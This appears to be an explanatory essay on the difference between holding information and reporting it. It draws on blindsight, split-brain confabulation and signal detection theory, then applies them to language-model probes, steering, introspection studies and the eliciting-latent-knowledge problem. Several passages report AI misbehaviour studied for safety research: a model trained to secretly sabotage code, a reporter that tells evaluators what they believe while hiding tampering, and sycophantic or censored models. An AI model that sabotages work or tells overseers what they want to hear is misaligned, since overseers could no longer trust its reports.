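# Access and report: why a system can represent information it does not disclose, and how to tell the two apart

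## What it means to have access to information and to report it

A person, an animal or a machine can have information that affects what it does and still be unable to state it. It can also make statements about itself that aren't based on any inner information. Psychologists and philosophers describe such cases by distinguishing access from report. Access is the availability of information to a system's own reasoning, choice and speech, and a report is the statement the system makes. Much of the evidence for this distinction comes from patients with brain damage, and researchers now apply the distinction to language models, the programs behind chatbots.

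One of those patients, D.B., had part of the visual cortex on the right side of his brain surgically removed in 1973. By his own account, this left him blind in a large region to the left of wherever he looks. Carey, Trevethan and colleagues (2012), in *Does delay impair localisation in blindsight?*, had him stare at a cross while a small striped patch appeared for a tenth of a second at one of four places in that region, then touch the spot on the screen where it had appeared. He rated his awareness on every trial and reported no experience of the patches. On average he missed the target by 2.74 degrees of visual angle, and neighbouring targets were 7 degrees apart. Five people of about his age with normal sight, who could see the patches, missed by 2.47 degrees. The difference was not significant, which means little by itself with such a small comparison group, but the raw figures are close.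 The patches had the same average brightness as the screen, so stray light could not have guided him.

Whether D.B. "knew" where the patch was has no good answer, because the everyday word "know" does not distinguish between representation, access and report. His brain *represented* the position, meaning that some internal state carried information about it, which an observer could recover by watching his finger. A system has *access* to information if it can use that information itself, and representation alone does not establish this. A *report* is an output, usually verbal, that a system offers as a statement of what it perceives, knows, thinks or is doing. D.B. touched the screen accurately, but he did not offer the touch as a statement that he had seen something there, and he reported seeing nothing.

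### Block's definition of access

The usual definition of access comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). Block counts a state as access-conscious if having it leaves a representation of its content "poised" for use as a premise in reasoning, in the rational control of action, and in the rational control of speech. Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* interprets being poised as having a certain kind of disposition, so information can be accessible even if no one ever uses it. The three conditions together are sufficient, but Block does not require all of them. He gives speech the least weight because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states, though he concedes that what a person can say is often the best practical guide to access.

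The word "rational" excludes blindsight, the psychological term for D.B.'s condition, from the definition. When an experimenter makes a patient with blindsight guess whether a line is vertical or horizontal, the guess is often right, but the patient cannot reason from the line's direction until he has heard and believed his own guess. Block imagines a "superblindsight" patient who learns to prompt himself, so that facts about the blind region pop into his thoughts. That patient would have access to those facts, but Block knew of no clear case of superblindsight.

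Block acknowledges that he chose where to draw this line, since access comes in degrees and kinds, and D.B. is a somewhat difficult case for it. When D.B. had to wait four seconds before touching the screen, his error barely changed (2.83 degrees, against 2.85 for the sighted group). To test whether he had guessed at once and remembered the guess, Carey and colleagues kept him from knowing when the patch appeared. They concluded that his skill did not depend on an early decision. Information that lasts through a delay and then guides a hand does more than trigger a reflex. But D.B. still needed the experimenter's cue, and by Block's standard a cued guess falls short of access.

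Block distinguishes this kind of access from phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, such as what it is like to see red or to be in pain. He considers experience distinct from anything a state does in a system. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) hold instead that being conscious of something is just its becoming available throughout the system. Studying access and report doesn't require settling this dispute, because whether information guides reasoning and whether a statement depends on that information are questions about cause and effect.

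### Four combinations, and several kinds of silence

Healthy people can also hold information they cannot access. Someone who counts the vowels in a string of words may afterwards recognise none of the words and do no better than chance at guessing which ones they were. But Block notes that if "reason" was among them, that person is more likely to complete the stem "rea-" as "reason".

The opposite failure is to give a report that isn't based on information the system has. A famous example is a patient called P.S. To control his epilepsy, surgeons had cut the fibres joining the two halves of his brain. His right hemisphere could read but not speak. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study...*, recount how experimenters flashed the command "stand up" to that hemisphere alone. He stood, and when the experimenter asked why, he said,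 "Oh, I needed to stretch." The answer came from his left hemisphere, which could speak but had not received the command.

This is confabulation, a sincere-seeming account of oneself produced without drawing on the state it describes. Neurologists use the word mainly for false memories that patients relate with no intent to deceive. In the broader sense used here, a confabulation can be true. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture.

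| | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Accessible** | A person with normal sight sees a patch and says where it was. | A witness recognises a face in a police photograph and keeps quiet. |
| **Not accessible** | P.S. explains that he stood up to stretch (confabulation). | D.B. touches the right spot and says he saw nothing. |

Someone whose brain held no trace of the patch would also say "nothing", so only the accuracy of D.B.'s pointing distinguishes him from a person who is simply ignorant of it.

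People fail to report what they know for several reasons, which look alike from outside. D.B. *cannot say* where the patch is, and the witness *will not say* whose face it is. Most of what people know goes unsaid because they *were not asked*. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to change something. A direct question is enough for someone who was not asked, and the witness may talk once he has no reason to hide the answer. Neither step helps D.B., who needs a task that does not depend on his claiming to see.

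A person who gives a false answer may be lying or confabulating, and the two can sound the same. The difference is that a liar has access to the truth, which P.S.'s speaking hemisphere lacked. The experimenters could confidently call his answer a confabulation only because they had supplied the real reason he stood up.

### Why psychologists measure awareness by asking

The nineteenth-century physiologist David Ferrier saw the value of verbal report because a human subject can describe a sensation, whereas a rabbit's cry at a pinched foot might be a mere reflex. The behaviourist movement, which John Watson launched in 1913, kept subjective experience out of experimental psychology for decades, but doctors continued to use patients' reports. LeDoux and colleagues cite Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon who in the 1930s and 1940s stimulated the brains of awake epileptic patients and collected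 their descriptions of what they experienced. Eye clinics also rely on report. To map a patient's visual field, they have the patient press a button at each spot of light. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* explains that a response of this kind is what it means in practice to have "seen" the light.

Asking people what they see can miss visual abilities they still have. Monkeys without visual cortex could still respond to things they looked at, while people with similar damage seemed entirely blind. Weiskrantz (2010), in *Blindsight in hindsight*, recalls that researchers had tested the two differently, asking people what they saw but making monkeys choose between stimuli. Some theorists had instead concluded that vision came to depend more on the cortex as brains evolved. When Weiskrantz, Elizabeth Warrington and their colleagues gave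 D.B. the same kind of forced choice as the monkeys, he could tell apart orientations, movements and simple shapes, which surprised both him and the researchers. The result also depended on how he responded. In the first experiments, according to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account of perception and conscious awareness*, D.B.'s eye movements matched the position of an unseen light only weakly, while his pointing matched it very clearly.

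Weiskrantz recorded both a forced choice and a report on every trial. After each choice, the patient pressed one of a set of "commentary keys" to indicate whether he had seen the stimulus or had answered on some other basis. The choice measures what the brain represents and the key press records what the patient reports, but neither measures access directly. If report is the test of access, then access without report is impossible by definition. Forced choice can't establish access either, because an accurate guess shows only that the information is present somewhere in the brain.

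Reports also depend on how the experimenter collects them. *Seeing without Seeing?* objects that most blindsight studies asked a yes-or-no question, which patients with severely degraded vision might answer "no". D.B. has at times described "feelings" when something appeared in his blind region. A person's "no" may reflect a high standard for saying "yes" as well as a lack of information. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, in a commentary published alongside Dehaene and Naccache's, recall Block's worry that people may have experiences which fade before they can describe them. Information that someone has just used in a decision could presumably fade in the same way. Reports still have value, but a missing report is poor evidence of missing access unless a second measure supports it.

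### What researchers can read and change inside a language model

Researchers can get a second measure from inside a language model by recording and altering the numbers it computes. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given any text, it scores every token in that vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Software picks a token according to the scores, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

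*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the steps between a language model's input and output. At each token position, the model keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, called the residual stream. At the start, this vector encodes little more than which token is there. Each layer in turn takes in the current vector and information from earlier positions, computes something from them, and adds the result to the vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get the scores for the next token. The numbers at a given layer and position are the model's activations. If the model has worked out that a passage is in Spanish, or that a line of text is nearly full, its activations hold that information.

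A *probe* is a simple classifier that recovers such information. To build one that distinguishes Spanish from French, a researcher runs the model on many passages in each language and records an activation vector *h* for each passage. The researcher then fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for Spanish and negative for French. If the formula also sorts new passages correctly, the activations represent which language a passage is in, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information. *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, a page of personal notes from Oliver's Notes, cautions that "the model knows X" is always relative to a readout. For example, a fact can be missing from the model's answers but recoverable from its activations with a probe.

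Researchers can learn what an activation pattern does by changing it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes one method, in which researchers record a model's activations on a prompt written in capital letters and subtract its activations on a control prompt. The result, *v*, represents the difference between the two prompts. In *steering*, researchers add a multiple of *v* to the activations at some layer while the model processes other text, replacing *h* with *h + αv*, where *α* sets the strength. The later layers compute from the altered activations, and a matching shift in the output shows that the pattern can influence what the model writes, but not that the model ordinarily relies on it. Replacing a pattern that the model has formed by itself tests that more closely.

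Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment on Claude, the company's own model. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the language as French. When asked about a famous author who wrote in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when the task was to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The information that guided its grammar apparently took a route that the edit did not affect.

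Models, like people, can leave information unreported for different reasons. When told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, Claude formed patterns for "nine" and then "seven" but wrote only the sentence, because the task did not require it to write the answer. A model that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage code had patterns for "secretly" and "deliberately" at the start of its replies to ordinary coding requests, even when the replies looked unremarkable. This resembles withholding, but the patterns alone cannot show whether the model would have answered a direct question honestly. Models also give inaccurate reports. Dehaene and Naccache cite work in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers bore little relation to the method it had used.

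Nondisclosure is hardest to classify when a system is unable to report the information. Language models track the number of characters in a line because it helps them predict where the line will break. Dehaene and Naccache note that this count is normally not among the patterns available for report, but becomes available when a task requires the model to use it. A language model may therefore be unable to report something only until it is asked, because the question can change what the model has access to.

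## Why a system can hold information that it does not report

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists give different explanations for why a system can hold information, such as a language model's character count, without reporting it. Several of these explanations can be true of one system at once, but each implies a different way to get the system to report the information.

### Information with no route to speech

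*Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* restates the puzzle that led the psychologist Bernard Baars to develop global workspace theory in the 1980s. The nervous system works mostly unconsciously, in parallel and with enormous capacity, yet it produces a stream of consciousness that is serial and very limited. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those that recognise faces or keep the body upright. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* explains that these processors work in isolation, exchanging information only along hard-wired or acquired pathways that serve their own task. Information from the balance system can therefore move a leg without reaching the processors that produce speech.

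Information escapes this isolation by entering the workspace, which broadcasts it to all the other processors. Only one coalition of processors can send its output there at a time, as Dehaene (2026) explained in a lecture on the theory. The broadcast serves reasoning and planning as well as speech. Because it reaches the processors that produce speech, Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, treat the ability to put information into words as a key sign that the information has entered the workspace. The theory does not require neurons, and researchers at Anthropic have found a similar arrangement inside Claude.

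Dehaene, Naccache and the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux turned Baars's idea into a hypothesis about the brain. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* lists three conditions that visual information must meet, on their account, before a person becomes conscious of it:

1. Neurons in the visual cortex must explicitly code for the feature in question.
2. Their activity must be strong enough, and last long enough, to reach a second stage of processing that involves the parietal and prefrontal cortex.
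3. The activity must "ignite", meaning that it becomes self-sustaining across much of the brain.

Ignition occurs about a quarter of a second after a visible stimulus appears, when the activity the stimulus caused suddenly amplifies itself and settles into a sustained state. A stimulus too weak to see causes only a local wave of activity that soon dies away. Dehaene and Naccache note that when a stimulus is exactly at the threshold, the same image can produce either outcome.

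A strong stimulus can also fail to enter the workspace, because the workspace handles only one representation at a time. People absorbed in one task may not notice a person in a gorilla costume. When two stimuli come close together, people may perceive the second one hundreds of milliseconds late. So, according to the theory, information can stay out of the workspace because it is too weak to ignite, because something else has crowded it out, or because it has no pathway in, as may be true of the details of balance. A shift of attention should bring information in only when it has been crowded out.

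Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, using predictions that supporters of both theories, including Dehaene, had agreed on in advance. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry the content of what they saw, and that it would ignite when a picture appeared and again when it vanished. Using electrodes inside the skull, the researchers could tell faces from objects with about 70% accuracy from prefrontal activity and more than 95% from activity at the back of the brain. But they mostly could not tell from prefrontal activity which way a face was turned, and the ignition predicted when a picture vanished generally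 did not occur. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that insensitive instruments cannot explain the missing ignition, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the pictures appeared. The theory's supporters have published their own interpretation of the data.

These results count against the proposed anatomy more than against the idea of routing. Participants could presumably have said which way a face was turned, so either people can report this information without much prefrontal involvement, or the recordings missed that involvement. Theorists could revise the anatomy and keep the computational core, as Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge, but that would make the core harder to test.

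### A high standard for saying "yes"

A person who is able to report evidence may also say "no" because the evidence is weaker than they require for a "yes". Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, separates the quality of the evidence from the person's threshold for saying "yes".

Suppose an observer has to say whether a faint light came on. On each trial her visual system produces a number, *x*, that measures the evidence for a light. The nervous system is noisy, so *x* varies from trial to trial. It follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, centred on 0 when there is no light and on 1 when there is. The observer is cautious and says "yes" only if *x* is above her response criterion, which is 2.

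On trials with a light, 2 is one standard deviation above the average, and *x* is above 2 15.9% of the time, so she fails to report about 84% of the lights. On trials without a light, 2 is two standard deviations above the average, and *x* is above 2 only 2.3% of the time.

Now the experimenter shows her two intervals, tells her that exactly one contains a light, and asks which. She no longer needs a criterion, because she can pick the interval with the larger *x*. The *x* from the interval with the light minus the *x* from the other has an average of 1 and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. She is right whenever this difference is above zero, which has a probability of Φ(1/√2), or 76.0%, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Even among pairs in which neither number reached 2, so that she would have said "no" to both intervals, she picks correctly about 73% of the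 time.

An observer can thus deny seeing a light and still guess well, without any second, unconscious visual system.

The theory also lets an experimenter test whether caution alone explains a failure to report. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, which is 1 here. An experimenter can calculate it from the answers alone. The yes-or-no rates of 15.9% and 2.3% place the criterion 1 and 2 standard deviations above the two centres, so *d′* is 2 − 1 = 1. The forced choices give √2 × 0.707, which is also 1. If a person's forced choices imply a clearly higher *d′* than their yes-or-no answers, caution alone does not explain the difference, and the reports probably draw on less information than the choices do. The comparison assumes bell curves of equal width and a steady criterion. A criterion that drifts from trial to trial would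 make the yes-or-no answers look less sensitive than the underlying evidence.

Lowering the criterion recovers reports but also produces more false alarms. If the experimenter pays the observer for every light she detects and she lowers her criterion to 0.5, her sensitivity is still 1, but she now reports 69% of the lights and also says "yes" on 31% of the trials without one.

This criterion differs from the minimum strength a signal needs to enter the workspace. A person can decide to say "yes" more readily, but according to workspace theory, that decision would not bring a weak signal into the workspace.

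### Information in a code that the reporting process cannot read

A system may also be unable to report information that lacks explicit coding, the first of the three conditions for visual awareness. The light-sensitive cells in the eye carry enough information to identify a friend's face, since everything the brain later sees of the face comes through them, but no cell there responds to that friend in particular. Connecting these cells directly to the speech system would be of little use unless something along the way recognised faces.

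The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, has examined the same obstacle in machines. One of its examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Some groups of cells form "gliders", patterns that travel across the grid. A program might predict the grid's future by tracking gliders instead of cells. It would then have the information needed to report whether a particular cell will be on, but it would have to convert a glider's position into a set of cells to give that answer.

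That conversion is easy. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* considers cases where conversion is hard because a single human concept depends on a large share of the AI's model of the world. ARC calls the difference between the human's and the AI's ways of describing the world an *ontology mismatch*, and *ARC's first technical report* presents translating between them as the core difficulty in getting an AI to say what it knows. Sometimes there may be nothing to translate. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) asks what an honest answer would be if the question concerns something that matches nothing in the system's model.

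If a system cannot report information because of its format, making the system more willing or more attentive will not help. Asking the question in different terms might, and an outside observer with a suitable decoder might be able to read the information. This explanation is easy to confuse with a missing route, because in both cases a researcher can read the information from inside the system but the system cannot report it. To tell the two apart, the researcher would have to convert the information into a form that the system already reports on other occasions and see whether the system then reports it.

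### Self-descriptions that come from inference

A system's statements about itself may go wrong because of how it composes them. Michael Gazzaniga, who studied the split-brain patient P.S. with LeDoux, attributed answers like "I needed to stretch" to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, which explains the person's behaviour using whatever evidence it has. On this view, healthy people also have an interpreter, but its errors are less obvious because it usually has better evidence than P.S.'s did.

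The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked why they chose something, people give a cause that seems plausible for that kind of choice. Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that outside observers, who know nothing of the person's inner states, often name the same causes. If people consulted the actual process, they should identify the causes more accurately than observers do. But Nisbett and Wilson exempted much of mental life from this claim, including what people are currently attending to, feeling or planning.

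In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people know their own beliefs and decisions through the same ability they use to interpret other people. He combines this with workspace theory and holds that the interpreting system receives only what the workspace broadcasts. On his account, the workspace broadcasts only sensations, images and inner speech, so people have to infer their own beliefs and decisions.

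Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich defend direct monitoring in *Mindreading* (2003). They propose a simple mechanism that takes a belief, such as that it is raining, and produces the further belief "I believe that it is raining" without interpreting behaviour. They accept that people rely on theories to explain *why* they believe or do something, so Nisbett and Wilson's evidence, which mostly concerns causes, does little to weaken the case for direct monitoring.

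Much of the remaining dispute is about current thoughts. Someone lying still in a dark room can apparently tell what she is thinking, even with no behaviour to interpret. Carruthers replies that she interprets her inner speech and images, so quickly that it feels direct. But the silent sentence "it's raining" could express a belief or be a line from a song, and she seems to know at once which it is. A defender of direct monitoring can take that as evidence of a monitor, while Carruthers can say that the context settles it. Her feeling of knowing immediately can't decide between them, because she would have it on either account.

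A mixed answer seems more likely than either extreme. Dehaene and Naccache hold that people can genuinely introspect, but largely only on slow, step-by-step thinking. Someone multiplying two large numbers in her head can say which digit she is carrying but not how she recognised the digits.

The accounts make different predictions. Suppose an experimenter could change a person's belief while leaving her behaviour, sensations and inner speech as they were. Her report should change if she monitors her beliefs directly, but stay the same if she infers them from that evidence. Such an isolated change is hard to make in a human brain.

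### Rewards for saying what the evaluator believes

A system may also have the information in a usable format and a way to report it, but have learned to say something else. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of ARC called this danger the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. Here "latent" means hidden from the people asking the questions.

Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, has learned to forecast what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. Suppose some series of actions would let a thief take the diamond and cover the camera with a screen playing a film of the diamond on its pedestal. The predictor may represent the theft to forecast the video, but the video looks normal. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says that in such cases the prediction model "knows" that someone has tampered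 with the camera. To find out what the predictor "knows", the developers train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor represents about the diamond. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the video. If the diamond is safe, both answer "yes". The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that after the theft, the translator answers "no", but the simulator still answers "yes" because the video is the same.

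Adding more questions that people can check will not separate the translator from the simulator. For a situation *s*, let *t(s)* be the true answer and *h(s)* the answer that a careful person would give from the available evidence. Assume that the predictor is right, so the translator outputs *t(s)*, while the simulator outputs *h(s)*. The developers can only reward agreement with *h(s)*, because that is their best judgement. If they train only on situations that they judge correctly, then *t(s)* = *h(s)*, and both reporters get a perfect score however many examples there are. If they include some situations that they misjudge, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

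Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the outcome of error-free training to a coin flip. ARC's worst case is less favourable. If the predictor's model of the world is much more complicated than a human's, simulating the human may be simpler and faster than translating, and training may favour the simpler solution.

In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for training methods that would reliably produce the translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but it described how each main family of proposals could fail. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the translator distinguishes situations that look the same on camera. ARC replied that a simulator could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and vary its answers without answering truthfully.

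A subtler proposal used a hypothetical series of thefts in which the screen goes up faster each time, until it goes up between two camera frames. The simulator's answer would flip at that point, although the thefts had hardly changed, so developers could penalise abrupt changes in answers. But the penalty could fall on the translator, because a small change in the predictor's internal state may represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, for example, adding the word "not" reverses a fact.

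Friedl and colleagues have since proved a general version of the difficulty. They define an honest answer as the one the system's own model of the world makes most probable, and a capable agent as one that acts optimally in every situation they consider. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every capable agent becomes a simulator of the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator if it does not favour any of the agents that do equally well on the training situations. So perfect feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty. The theorem does not show how likely a dishonest result is, and it does not rule out methods that favour some agents because of how they work inside.

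ARC had already suspected that a solution would require examining a model's structure as well as its answers. Probes are one way to do that. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes for truthfulness generalized reasonably well to new kinds of material after limited training, and described them as a promising approach to ELK. But a probe trained only on statements that people judge correctly has the same ambiguity, because it may detect what people believe instead of what is true.

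### What would recover the missing report

| Obstacle | A better question | A lower response criterion | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No route | Helps if it draws attention to information that can enter the workspace | No | Only if it creates a route |
| High criterion | A forced choice reveals the information | Yes, with more false alarms | Yes, if it changes the criterion |
| Unreadable format | Only if new terms fit the system's own code | No | Yes, if someone can supply correct translations |
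| Inference about oneself | Only if it brings out better evidence | Produces more claims, not better ones | May improve the inferences without giving access to the state |
| Reward for agreement | May help, but cannot guarantee honesty | No | Works on checkable questions, with no guarantee beyond them |

Language models can report some information well when asked directly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used many of a model's responses about a case to infer how probable the model took an event to be, then compared this with the model's answer when asked directly for the probability. For the best models, the direct answer accounted for over 90% of the predictive performance of the belief inferred from all the responses. Weaker models summarised their beliefs much less well. The method detects only beliefs that affect the responses, so it could miss information that a model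 does not express in them.

Further training can make a model more truthful even after it has learned to give false answers. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models whose developers had trained them to suppress political facts. They found that training these models on unrelated examples of honesty made them more truthful, though no technique they tried removed every falsehood.

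In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried a method aimed more directly at the ELK problem. They rewarded a small language model for agreeing with users about simple sums, even when the users were wrong, and labelled each example with how easily the evaluator could be swayed. They trained the model with labels from 33% to 100%, then tested it with a label of 0%, meaning an evaluator who could not be swayed. The model accepted 21.6% of the wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. But three of the nine training runs did not produce this improvement.

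ARC objected to methods of this type during its contest because a model may learn to imitate an evaluator that is better than any it saw in training but could still miss some kinds of tampering. Arithmetic problems can't show whether this happens, because anyone can check the answers.

The results of training are hardest to interpret if self-descriptions come from inference. A person who studies the psychology of choice may explain her own choices more accurately only because she has a better theory of how people choose.

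## Criteria for telling a grounded self-report from a confabulated one

A self-report can be accurate without drawing on the state it describes, because a good theory of how people or models behave can also produce one. Psychologists have long had criteria for deciding whether people are aware of what they know, and since 2025 computer scientists and philosophers have proposed others for language models.

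### Tests of awareness in people

The psychological criteria concern whether a person knows that she has the knowledge her performance shows. Augusto (2011), in *Unconscious knowledge*, calls this knowledge about one's own knowledge "metaknowledge" and treats blindsight as knowledge without it.

In 1984 Jim Cheesman and Philip Merikle distinguished two thresholds of awareness. Suppose an experimenter flashes one of four words and makes the flash shorter each time. At the *subjective threshold*, people start saying they can't tell the words apart, although they may still pick the right one 40% of the time. At the *objective threshold*, which comes at shorter flashes, they are right only 25% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

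By the objective standard, perception is unconscious only if people score at chance on a direct test while an indirect measure shows an effect. For example, they might be unable to identify a word (*d′* = 0) that still speeds up their next response by 20 milliseconds. This avoids counting perception as unconscious when cautious people deny seeing what they saw. But *Measuring unconscious cognition* notes that the standard works only if chance performance implies no awareness. The standard also has the odd result that D.B., who could point to the patches, was aware of them, although by the subjective standard he was not.

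Two criteria that Zoltán Dienes and other psychologists use apply the subjective standard to individual answers. *Visual statistical learning in children and young adults* defines both:

- The *guessing criterion* counts knowledge as unconscious if people score above chance when they claim to be guessing. Someone who marks 100 two-choice answers as guesses and gets 65 of them right meets it.
- The *zero-correlation criterion* counts knowledge as unconscious if confidence is unrelated to accuracy. Someone who is right 70% of the time when sure and 70% of the time when unsure meets it.

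A person who is right on 60% of her "guesses" and 80% of her confident answers meets the guessing criterion but not the zero-correlation criterion. She may have some knowledge that she is aware of and some that she isn't. Or her evidence may vary in strength, and she may call her answer a guess whenever the evidence is weak. The cautious observer who said "no" to both intervals but picked the one with the light 73% of the time would meet the guessing criterion without any unconscious perception.

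Dienes, in *Assumptions of Subjective Measures of Unconscious Mental States*, analyses such biases using higher-order thought theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious only if the person has a suitable thought about being in it. On this theory, some biases are not measurement errors, because if the observer sincerely thinks she is guessing, her knowledge really is unconscious. This argument works only for people who accept the theory, and it leaves open whether she could have used the information in her reasoning.

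In *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, Shanks and St. John (1994) examined the evidence that people can learn without awareness and set two conditions for claiming that they have. One, the *information criterion*, is that the awareness test must cover the same information that drives the performance. Suppose people sort 65% of new letter strings correctly but can't state the rule that generated them. If remembering common letter pairs is enough to score 65%, their ignorance of the rule is irrelevant, and the experimenter should have asked about pairs.

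The *sensitivity criterion* requires the awareness test to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. If someone gets 60% of 200 sorting trials right, chance is an unlikely explanation, because guessing would do as well only about 0.3% of the time. On an awareness test of ten yes-or-no questions, the same 60% is six right answers, which guessing would match or beat 38% of the time. The experimenter could mistake those answers for guesses and wrongly conclude that the person is unaware of what she knows. Using 200 questions would fix the sensitivity, but they would also have to cover the right information, which here is letter pairs rather than the rule.

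Open-ended questions are especially likely to be insensitive tests of knowledge. *Implicit learning of unfamiliar tone sandhi patterns in lexical recognition* notes that they can miss knowledge people hold with little confidence or forget before answering. *Negative Affect Reduces Performance in Implicit Sequence Learning* uses Bayesian statistics to distinguish results that support an absence of knowledge from inconclusive ones.

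Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a finer measure, *meta-d′*, in 2012. *Contested science* defines it as the *d′* that would have produced a person's confidence ratings if she had made ideal use of her evidence when rating her confidence. Suppose two people both have a *d′* of 2 and favour neither answer, so each is right 84% of the time. One is right on 96% of her confident answers and 72% of the others, which ideal use of the evidence could produce, so her meta-*d′* is 2. The other is right 84% of the time whether confident or not, so her meta-*d′* is 0. The M-Ratio is meta-*d′* divided by *d′*, so it is 1 for the first person and 0 for the second.

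Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures of metacognition by altering real data to lower confidence on some correct answers and raise it on some errors. Changing 6% of the trials in one data set cut the average meta-*d′* from 1.14 to 0.72, so the measure does fall when confidence matches accuracy less well. But many of the measures depended strongly on how well people did the task, and most gave the same person rather different scores on different occasions.

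Even a perfect measure of how well confidence tracks accuracy would not show whether that confidence comes from access to one's own internal states. Someone who lowers her confidence whenever the light is dim may get a high meta-*d′*, but an onlooker who can see the light could judge her accuracy just as well. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites Asher Koriat's finding that people's apparent ability to monitor their memory comes from shallow cues such as familiarity rather than direct access to the memory. Most of the definitions for language models try to rule out reports made without such access.

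### Definitions for language models

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose the least demanding definition, under which a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and that state or mechanism helped cause the report. This excludes reports that only imitate human ones. When they asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, the model claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it could not have done. They concluded that it was most likely imitating how human writers talk about their work.

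Comșa and Shanahan's example of a report that passes concerns *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature *T*, a token with score *z* has a probability proportional to *e^(z/T)*. With only two candidates, scoring 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time at temperature 0.5 but 62% of the time at 2. They set an older Gemini model to 0.5 and asked whether its temperature was high or low. The model considered the style of its recent responses and correctly answered that it was relatively low. At 1.5 it denied having such a setting, and it could identify the high temperature only when they had it write more text to judge from.

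The temperature affected the text and the text affected the answer, so the temperature and the answer are causally linked. Comșa and Shanahan accept this link even though it runs through text anyone can read. Some theories of human introspection, including Carruthers's, hold that people also learn about their own minds by interpreting evidence.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic asks for more. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a model's description of its internal state has to meet four criteria:

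1. *Accuracy.* The description must be true. A model that claims to know something it doesn't know fails.
2. *Grounding.* The description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The model that calls itself a transformer because of its training is accurate but fails here.
3. *Internality.* The causal influence must not pass through the model's own earlier output. Suppose a model notices that its last few replies were bizarre and infers that a user has tricked it into ignoring its safety training. Its report may be accurate and grounded, but it fails this criterion.
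4. *Metacognitive representation.* The model must register internally that it is in the state before or while it reports it. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then just give in to the tendency. The resulting sentence meets the first three criteria, but the model did not recognise its state until it had finished the sentence.

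Lindsey tested whether the model notices an unexpected thought, but he did not test the fourth criterion directly. A tendency to say "love" does not by itself make the model answer "yes" when asked if it notices such a thought, so a model that answers correctly has probably registered something about its own state.

A report can also be grounded without being accurate. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* and later studies inserted concepts into models' activations. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that models could detect that something was there but often named the wrong concept. Their reports of detecting something depended on the altered state, but the concepts they named were largely guesses.

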